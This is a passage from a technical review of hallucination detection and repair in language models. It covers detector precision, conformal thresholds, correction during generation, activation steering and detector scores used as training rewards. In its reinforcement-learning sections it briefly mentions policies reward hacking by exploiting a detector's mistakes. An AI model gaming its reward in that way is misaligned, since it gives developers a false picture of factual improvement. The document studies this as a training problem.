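This detector's precision would be 93% on a benchmark in which half the claims are false, 85% when 30% are false and 41% when 5% are. Deleting flagged claims removes more true claims than false ones whenever $\pi$ is below $f/(r+f)$, about 7% here. A system designed for a model that makes many errors can therefore start removing more true claims than false ones after an upgrade to a more accurate model, even if the detector is as good as before.

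After deletion, the false share becomes

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

This is lower than $\pi$ whenever $r$ is greater than $f$, so even a detector that barely beats random deletion raises factual precision.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deletion with two kinds of repair on 916 answers that models wrote from retrieved documents and a detector then flagged. One kind of repair was extractive, and the other had a model rewrite the flagged claims. Judges from three families of language model agreed that all three approaches reduced hallucination. Deletion reduced it most, and rewriting preserved the most content. The study had no human ratings, so it draws no conclusion about which approach is best for readers.

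The same study tested whether a larger detector is better. It trained detectors with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters five times each, and one run of each size failed. Among the usable runs, the larger detector's F1 score was 3.9 points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Increasing size alone therefore did not produce detectors that clearly differed in quality, which are needed to test whether better detectors produce better repairs.

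### Choosing a threshold that meets a target

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a response into claims and score each one, giving higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true. They keep the claims that score at or above a threshold and merge them into a new response. They set the threshold so that everything left is true with at least a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$, which a fixed threshold does not guarantee.

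Setting the threshold takes a sample of $n$ responses whose claims people have already checked. For each response, the method finds the lowest safe threshold, which lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. It then sorts these $n$ values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new response comes from the same distribution as the sample, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. With 25 checked responses and a target of 80%, $k$ is 21 and the guarantee is 21/26, or about 81%.

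The argument works for any scorer, including one that assigns random numbers. With a poor scorer, the system meets the target by deleting almost everything. The target fixes how often a response is free of errors, so the benefit of a better detector is that the system keeps more true claims.

AUROC only partly predicts how many claims are kept, because the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose a response has eight true claims and two false ones. One scorer ranks four true claims first, then a false one, the other four true claims, and the second false one. Another ranks six true claims first, then both false ones, and then the last two true claims. Both put the true claim higher in 12 of the 16 true-false pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But a threshold that excludes both false claims keeps four true claims with the first scorer and six with the second, because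 one false claim with a high score excludes more true claims than two with lower scores.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's responses to 50 requests from each of three collections, and checked every claim by hand. They compared five scorers: random numbers, the claim's position in the response, GPT-4's stated confidence, how often the claim appeared in five other samples, and an oracle with the correct labels. The frequency scorer did particularly well. On biographies, it raised the share of responses with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On real Google searches and mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 points, removing about a quarter of the claims for the searches and a tenth for the mathematics.

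The system cut detail from most of the biographies without deleting them entirely. In one, about a Canadian journalist, it removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations. It kept his profession, his newspaper and his teaching work.

The guarantee is an average over possible samples and new requests, so a particular threshold can do better or worse. In these experiments, the share of error-free responses varied between random splits of the data with a standard deviation of about nine points. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking about subjects unlike those in the sample. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the method treats each remaining claim separately, requiring only that the true facts imply it. That suits biographies better than mathematics, where deleting one step can leave later steps without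 support even if they are true.

### Correcting text as the model writes

Correction can preserve information that deletion would lose, but only if the system has something better to write. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, used web searches to provide it. Their system checks each sentence before the model writes the next:

1. The model lists the important names, dates and other concepts in the sentence.
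2. The system picks out the concepts the model is unsure about, using the lowest probability of any token in each. An average could hide a doubtful first name followed by an obvious surname.
3. The model writes a yes/no question about each uncertain concept, and the system searches the web for evidence.
4. If the evidence contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites it and continues from the corrected version.

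In their example, the model writes that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida. The search returns a different birthplace, and the model changes its sentence to say Austin, Texas.

Varshney and colleagues tested detection and repair on GPT-3.5 articles about 150 topics, checking the first five sentences of each. The detection step caught about 88% of the hallucinations, and the repair step fixed 57.6% of the ones caught. Repairs prompted by false alarms introduced no new hallucinations. The full system reduced the hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%.

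The separate detection and repair rates imply a smaller improvement than the full system achieved. Catching 88% of errors and repairing 57.6% of those would fix about half of all errors and leave an error rate of about 23%. This calculation is rough because Varshney and colleagues measured the two steps separately from the full system. The full system probably did better because the model hallucinated more often when it had already hallucinated earlier in the same article, so an early correction can prevent later mistakes. An AUROC measured on finished articles would not capture this benefit. The web searches also gave the system evidence that GPT-3.5 lacked, so the improvement does not reflect detection alone.

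When a system has no outside evidence, it can have the model try again. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) does this with vision-language models. Each model is first fine-tuned on 1.3 million examples, with special markers that show whether a phrase matches the image. As the fine-tuned model writes a description, it also estimates the probability that the current phrase should get the "unsupported" marker. If the probability passes a threshold, the system goes back to the last phrase it accepted and samples a new continuation with more randomness. After ten failures, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence. After 50 attempts, it stops and returns the text with a warning. The system can also add a hint to the prompt that names the doubtful phrases.

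Fine-tuning changes the generator, so the original model is the wrong baseline for judging the detector. Wu and colleagues also report results for the fine-tuned model without resampling. These figures are for LLaVA-1.5 on the AMBER photographs:

| Version | Invented share of objects mentioned | Descriptions with an invented object | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
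| Fine-tuned, no resampling | 7.2% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| With resampling | 6.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| With resampling and hints | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| The same, with a threshold ten times lower | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

Resampling with hints reduced the share of descriptions containing invented content by about six points and completeness by one point. Lowering the threshold reduced that share by another 20 points, but the descriptions then mentioned only about half as many of the real objects. The last two rows use the same detector and therefore have the same AUROC, so a developer couldn't predict from the AUROC which of these two outcomes to expect.

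At the ordinary threshold, the detector only weakly separated good descriptions from bad ones. It triggered resampling for 63% of the photographs, and the invented share among the other 37% was still 5.1%, compared with an average of 7.2% before resampling. The detector would look mediocre as a classifier of whole descriptions, but it was good enough to improve them, perhaps because an unnecessary retry usually does little harm. Wu and colleagues found no case in which the system replaced a correct phrase with an invented one.

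The gains did not extend to yes/no questions. On POPE, the full system had the same F1 score as the original LLaVA-1.5 (85.9), and with two other models it scored slightly below the originals. Wu and colleagues used a much higher threshold for these questions, so the system would have intervened less often. But even with more interventions, retrying would help little when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".

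Finding a doubtful answer is also different from finding the doubtful words in it, as *OSCAR* (2026) illustrates. The method looks for disagreement between parallel runs of a diffusion language model, which writes by refining a whole passage over several passes. On average over three sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.865 with one model, about two points above the best trained detector. On CommonsenseQA, one of the three, the score separated right answers from wrong ones well but pointed to no uncertain words for the system to correct. On longer responses to requests from RAGTruth, the method reduced the number of hallucinated passages by 38% to 44%. (Prasad and colleagues guide corrections with a probe, but they also train the generator, so their results bear on a different claim.)

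### Declining to answer

Wu and colleagues also tested their system on HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images. Some questions rest on a false premise and others ask for information that the image doesn't contain. A third group has answers that are hard to see. When the detector rejected everything the model wrote, the system took this as a sign that the question had no answer, and prompted the model to point out the false premise or the missing information. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5:

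| Type of question | Original model | Ordinary threshold | Threshold ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 10.7% | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| False premise | 17.1% | 31.8% | 29.4% |
| Answer hard to see | 39.5% | 31.5% | 18.7% |
| All questions | 22.6% | 30.7% | 32.3% |

The lower threshold gave the best overall accuracy, but it cut accuracy on questions that the image could answer to less than half of the original model's. The overall figure depends on how many unanswerable questions the benchmark contains. If a product's users mostly asked about things visible in their photographs, the original model would serve them better than either version with the detector.

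## Steering a model along a direction that detects falsehood

A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights also define a direction, and a developer can steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction while it writes. Unlike using the probe as a reward, steering requires no further training of the model. Steering has made short answers more truthful in some models, but the most accurate probe's direction often steers less effectively than the difference between the average activations on true and false statements.

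### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, ITI for short. It acts on attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry information between tokens. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 of them. The method has five steps:

1. The model reads 5,918 pairs of a TruthfulQA question and a true or false reference answer. The researchers record each head's activation at the last token.
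2. They train one probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probe estimates the probability that the answer is true as $\text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the head's activation and $\theta$ the learned weights.
3. They keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, they choose a direction. It can be the probe's weights or the line from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
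5. While the model writes, they push each chosen head along its direction at every token.

For each chosen head, the update is

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

As before, $x$ is the head's activation, but $\theta$ is now the chosen direction. The standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction is $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. ITI leaves the other heads unchanged, and the model combines the outputs of all the heads as usual. After a search, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. The push doesn't depend on the text, so a developer can store it in the model as a constant, with almost no extra computation.

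A model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", so TruthfulQA's main score for written answers is the share that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge these qualities. As the strength increases, the model declines to comment more often, and the product rises and then falls. These are the results before and after steering, with the informative share worked out from the other two figures:

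| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 97% → 94% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Declining to answer can't explain Alpaca's improvement, because almost all its steered answers were informative. Vicuna's answers lost more information than Alpaca's when steered. In all three models, scores rose much more on written answers than on multiple-choice questions.

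Steering was not clearly better than a good prompt. In a comparison that used 5% of the questions as examples, putting them in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a product of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI. Combining the two gave 51.4%.

Some of the "truthful" answers were also false. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the unsteered model answered that Salieri killed him. The steered model answered that the two were not contemporaries, which is also wrong, but the study lists this as a change from false to true. It also counts "Auckland is the capital of New Zealand" as true. When Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers themselves, without knowing which were steered, they found that the automatic judge slightly overrated truthfulness, but saw no sign that it favoured the steered or unsteered model.

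### Information that probes recover and answers do not express

The most accurate single-head probe in LLaMA-7B was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues report a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, which they take as evidence that the model has information it doesn't express. The gap seems even larger in their published scores, where only 31.6% of the model's written answers were truthful, 52 points below the probe's accuracy.

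However, the two figures measure different tasks. The probe classifies supplied answers, and labeling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time, while generating answers has no comparable baseline. The probe was also trained on other TruthfulQA answers, so it may have learned how the benchmark's false answers tend to be phrased.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of supplied answers by probing four models on the models' own text. They found that the signal is strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

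Part of that signal reflects the question rather than the answer. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. But Orgad and colleagues also report that probes can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, in some cases even when the model consistently writes a wrong one. This is better evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use, and a system could use such a probe to choose between samples.

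Steering a model's activations along a direction that detects falsehood won't necessarily produce the right answer. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. If so, a direction learned from trivia may not help much with a mathematical proof.

### Why the best classifier may steer poorly

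Suppose a model represents each statement by two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The average true statement is at (1, 0) and the average false one is at (−1, 0). Formal wording, which is unrelated to truth, raises both numbers equally, and informal wording lowers both equally. Formality has a standard deviation of 2, and each number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A detector that uses only $x$ often classifies formally worded false statements as true. If all this variation is normally distributed, its AUROC is about 0.75. A detector that computes $x - y$ removes the effect of formality and reaches about 0.98. $y$ averages zero for both true and false statements, so it carries no information about truth by itself. It helps only by showing how much of $x$ is due to formality.

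For steering, the simpler direction is better. Adding (2, 0) moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one. Adding the more accurate detector's direction, (1, −1), moves it to (0, −1). The statement's detector score rises from −1 to 1, matching that of an average true statement, but $x$ moves only halfway to the true average. If the model's later layers rely mainly on $x$, steering has half the intended effect. If they separate truth from formality as well as the detector does, they will treat the statement as true but less formal, so the style of the text may change too.

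### Comparing directions for classification and effect

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this difference with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They trained logistic-regression probes to separate true statements from false ones, and also took the difference between the averages for true and false statements as a second kind of direction. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised its own probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one, as in the example above.

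They then gave LLaMA-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. An effect of 0 means that the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real truths. These are the effects on false statements:

| Training statements | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
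|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus negated versions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Difference-of-means and logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13-billion-parameter model, steering with the difference of means had several times the effect of logistic regression in most rows. Its advantage was much smaller on the larger model, where logistic regression did slightly better with both sets of city statements when Marks and Tegmark pushed true statements towards false.

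A direction that classifies statements better can have a weaker effect when used for steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but on the smaller model it reduced the effect of steering along the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising and don't explain it.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with written answers. On LLaMA-7B, steering along the probe's direction raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. But they used the best strength for each direction, and the difference of means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more, so some of its advantage could come from stronger steering.

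Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed that explanation by comparing directions that disturbed neutral text equally. They built a range of directions from the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects for other features, as $x - y$ did in the example. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means.

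In three models from different families, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The truthfulness test measured the likelihood of supplied answers, which an intervention could change without improving free-form text.

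### Scoring detection and steering separately

Most of these experiments compare only a few directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models. It measured how well each method detected text containing a concept and how well it steered the model to include that concept in its responses. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The steering score combined the three ratings so that a failure on any one lowered it sharply.

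| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three detectors were statistically tied, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. ReFT-r1, the best of them at steering, learns a single direction for both tasks at once. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, and choosing the feature with the best AUROC made detection much better but steering slightly worse. Across the eight methods that work on activations, the rank correlation between the published detection and steering scores is only about 0.3.

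The steering scores also depend on how researchers set up each method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to the level of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, by using supervision to choose and label features. Making a model mention a bridge is also an easier goal to define than making its response true, which may need a different correction for every question. AxBench is therefore good evidence that detection and steering are separate abilities, but it doesn't measure factuality.

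### Replications across models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One was DoLa, which aims to improve factuality by contrasting the predictions of early and late layers. The other two use internal vectors to make a model perform a task. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The study didn't test ITI, but its results are a reason to distrust steering claims based on two or three models.

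Steering along probe directions has also failed in some tests. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters at six strengths, and none of the 42 combinations turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one. The steering changed only one layer at one position, whereas ITI changes many heads at every token. The smaller models may also have lacked the facts.

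In preliminary experiments on one model, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) removed a direction that detected hallucinations with about 80% accuracy. The model still hallucinated, because later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so answering correctly apparently also depended on it.

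Some evidence, however, suggests that easily detected behaviours are easier to steer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better on datasets where the two classes of activation were further apart, although it often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. This doesn't mean that a more accurate detector of one behaviour gives a better direction for steering it.

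Other studies have reproduced truthfulness steering on tasks where the model chooses from fixed answers, so their results don't show that it would write more accurately. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a truth direction from a base model changed the TRUE/FALSE labels given by its instruction-tuned version about as well as the tuned model's own direction did. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to about 5% and 7% on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

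### Evidence from open-ended answers

The ITI result for Alpaca is still the best evidence that steering can improve written answers. Truthfulness doubled, and almost every answer stayed informative. However, the answers were short, and the directions came from other questions in the same benchmark. With the same directions, LLaMA-7B also improved on other benchmarks, by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and about 4.5 on MMLU, but those tests only compared the likelihoods the model assigned to supplied answers.

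*REAL* (2025) proposes a new way to choose which parts of a model to steer. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, its version of ITI raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 54.6% to 77.6%. Informativeness rose from 6.2% to 27.6%, so most answers were still uninformative. The baseline is probably the original ITI, not the unsteered model, because the paper gives a different baseline for its version of another steering method. The comparison therefore supports the new selection method more than steering itself.

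For longer text, *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B along a probe's direction as it summarised news articles. GPT-4.1 judged the hallucination rate of the summaries to be 0.86 with strong steering towards hallucination and 0.35 with equally strong steering away from it, so the direction clearly affected what the model wrote. But repetition rose from below 0.05 in the first setting to 0.84 in the second. A repetitive summary makes fewer claims, so part of the lower hallucination rate may reflect worse writing.

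Steering can also reduce false answers by making the model abstain. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards the activations typical of questions the models couldn't answer. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors the models repeated consistently. Among errors where at least one sample had been right, steering corrected 3% to 11%, about as many as a random push did (6% to 9%).

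Steering at a constant strength also affects answers that were already right. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) addresses this weakness of ITI by adjusting the strength to the text. Sadeghi and Becker tried steering only on the questions that the probe flagged. In the LLaMA model, this reduced the rise in abstention on questions the model had answered correctly from 7 points to 2, while keeping 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. A simpler detector, based on how uncertain the model was about its first word, did better on LLaMA but not on the other two models. On LLaMA, it kept 90% of the gain from constant steering, with a little under half the rise in abstention.

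## Whether a more accurate detector is a better training signal

A more accurate detector can be a worse training signal, at least early in training. Theory and experiments on general response quality both support this, but the evidence on factuality is weaker. Several studies report fewer hallucinations after training a model on a detector's scores. Most test only one detector, though, and some evaluate the results with that same detector or with the system that labelled its training data.

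### From a score to a reward

In the usual set-up, the policy writes several responses to the same request and the detector scores each one. An update then makes the responses with better scores more likely. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, bases the size of each push on the response's advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for response $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses to that request. The algorithm compares only responses to the same request, so a detector that recognises only which requests are hard gives every response an advantage of zero and teaches the policy nothing. (Other methods have the detector rank or label a fixed set of responses before training begins.)

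Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and one response scores 0.14 points higher than another, then at the optimum the ratio of its probability to the other's is about four times what it was in the original model. A larger $\lambda$ limits how far the policy can exploit the detector's mistakes, but it limits real improvement just as much.

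Rewarding factual precision alone encourages short or vague answers, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also rewards detail and relevance.

### The Accuracy Paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) directly varied the accuracy of the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on a reward model. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, all under a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. Separate reward models scored factuality, relevance and completeness. They trained the factuality reward models for between 2 and 1,256 steps, which produced accuracies from 64% to 77%.

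Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies for all three sizes of T5. The same pattern appeared for relevance and completeness. Chen and colleagues suggest that a highly accurate reward model leads the policy to overfit, while a moderately accurate one keeps training stable.

However, "highly accurate" here means 77% accuracy. The 64% accuracy at the low end may come from little more than predicting the more common label, since two training steps teach a model very little. The study therefore compares weak detectors with mediocre ones, and its results don't show what would happen with a detector that was right 95% of the time.

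The final judge of factuality was another reward model, with an accuracy of 77.8%, about the same as the best reward model it was helping to assess. A judge this unreliable can easily put two similar policies in the wrong order. Chance also makes the top policy more likely to come from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range than from the most accurate one. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the top policy only one time in ten. Mistakes shared by the judge and the reward models don't obviously explain the paradox, because they would probably favour policies trained on the reward models most like the judge, which are the most accurate ones.

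The amount of training may have differed too. To prevent reward hacking, Chen and colleagues stopped a run when the policy had drifted too far from the original model. If a reward model moved the policy quickly, its run could have reached that limit sooner, leaving fewer steps to improve the policy.

They acknowledge using only one dataset, one family of generators and one reward-model architecture. Their result is a good reason not to assume that accuracy is enough, but it doesn't show that moderate accuracy is best.

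### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A stronger argument comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that a reward model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and this spacing determines how strongly the policy responds. They measure it by reward variance, which for a given request is

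$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's outputs. Outputs that the policy almost never writes barely affect this number.

Take a request for someone's birthday with three possible responses. The table gives the true value of each and the scores from two reward models:

| Response | True value | Compressed reward | Less accurate reward |
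|---|---|---|---|
| The right date | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A wrong date | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The compressed reward orders all three pairs correctly. The less accurate one gets a pair wrong, because it prefers a wrong date to an admission of ignorance. Suppose the policy starts by giving each response a probability of one third, and has one adjustable number for each response. Ignoring the drift penalty, and with $v$ for true value, the policy's average true value first rises at a rate of

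$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_y v(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$$

Both rewards average zero. The rate is (0.1 + 0.1)/9, or 0.022, for the compressed reward and 1/9, or 0.111, for the less accurate one. The model learns five times as fast from the less accurate reward because that reward separates the right date sharply from everything else. The less accurate reward has a variance of 0.67, compared with 0.0067 for the compressed reward.

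Multiplying the compressed reward by ten would solve the problem here, and the policy would then learn twice as fast from it as from the other reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has much the same effect, although it also magnifies random noise in scores that barely differ. Rescaling across a whole dataset is less reliable, because a detector may use most of its scoring range to separate gibberish that the policy never writes, while giving plausible answers similar scores.

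Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training requests. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward is. They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, and the second also assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, as in the birthday example.

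### Tests on larger models

Razin and colleagues' experiments drop these assumptions. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on requests from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of requests and rated responses. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from the policy. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ordering but made the differences between its scores smaller.

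| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

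A perfectly accurate reward whose scores were squeezed close together raised the policy's true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true score. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on the policy's outputs and −0.51 on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

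These correlations appear to rest on six rewards, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rank the other five in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Razin and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy and improvement depends on which rewards are tested.

The last column matters more for hallucination detectors. The reward model trained without any of the policy's outputs scored best of the five on UltraFeedback but worst on the policy's own text. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile provided poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who chose a detector as a reward based on its benchmark score on other models' text could run into the same problem.

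The advantage of a less accurate reward was also temporary. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, which was the "truth" in this experiment. With longer training, the gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner, and the true score could start to fall. More accurate rewards also typically reached a given true score with less drift from the original model. (Accuracy matters more in best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.)

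Reward variance doesn't clearly explain the Accuracy Paradox in Chen and colleagues' data. They report that the best factuality reward gave less variable scores than the most accurate one, but in their analysis they say the best reward's scores were more varied. They also seem to measure variation over the course of training, not between answers to the same question.

### Why the best reward depends on the policy

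Suppose a second policy almost never produces the right birthday, and splits its answers equally between "I don't know" and a wrong date. The less accurate reward now trains this policy to guess, and the policy's average true value falls at a rate of 0.125. Under the compressed reward, it rises at a rate of 0.0125. The same less accurate reward, with the same accuracy, was the better of the two for the first policy.

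Razin and colleagues prove a similar result with two rewards, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer learns quickly from the first reward. It hardly learns from the second, because all its likely answers get the same low score.

They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. Which reward model was most effective depended on the policy, and the most accurate one was not necessarily the best. High variance in a reward model's scores did not guarantee effectiveness either. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but too many of those scores were wrong for the true score to rise accordingly.

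A detector can become less useful for training a policy as the policy improves and the detector flags fewer of its responses. Suppose the detector gives yes/no verdicts and the algorithm compares responses in groups of eight. The detector then provides no signal for a group in which it flags nothing. If the flags are independent, such groups make up 6% of the total when the detector flags 30% of responses, but 78% when it flags 3%.

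None of these experiments measured factuality, because ArmoRM scores general quality. The mathematics applies to any reward, but it is still unknown how strongly variance matters for real hallucination detectors.

### Training a model to repair its own claims

Prasad and colleagues give the most detailed account of training with hallucination probes. Their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), starts from Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google:

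1. The model writes long answers to about 21,000 factual requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts almost 5 million claims from them and checks each one with web searches. About 23% are unsupported.
2. The researchers train four probes on the original model's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether it is false. The other two grade attempts to correct or retract a false claim.
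3. During training, the policy writes new answers, and the system flags every claim whose estimated probability of being false is at least 0.7.
4. For each flagged claim chosen for training, the system samples 32 possible repairs. The matching probe scores them, while the original model checks that they are readable and specific.
5. An update makes the better repairs more likely. Training takes 360 steps.

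The probe that detects false claims selects the claims to work on but doesn't supply the reward, most of which comes from the two repair probes. The detection probe's accuracy therefore measures the training signal only indirectly.

That probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, at the fixed threshold, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. These figures measure different things from AUROC, so they don't by themselves show a decline. From the published counts, the probe wrongly flagged only about 2% of the claims that were not hallucinations. A detector that catches 56% of falsehoods at that false positive rate could still have a very high AUROC. Conditions did change between the two tests, however, because in use the probe had to read the trained policy's activations and rely on another probe to find the claims.

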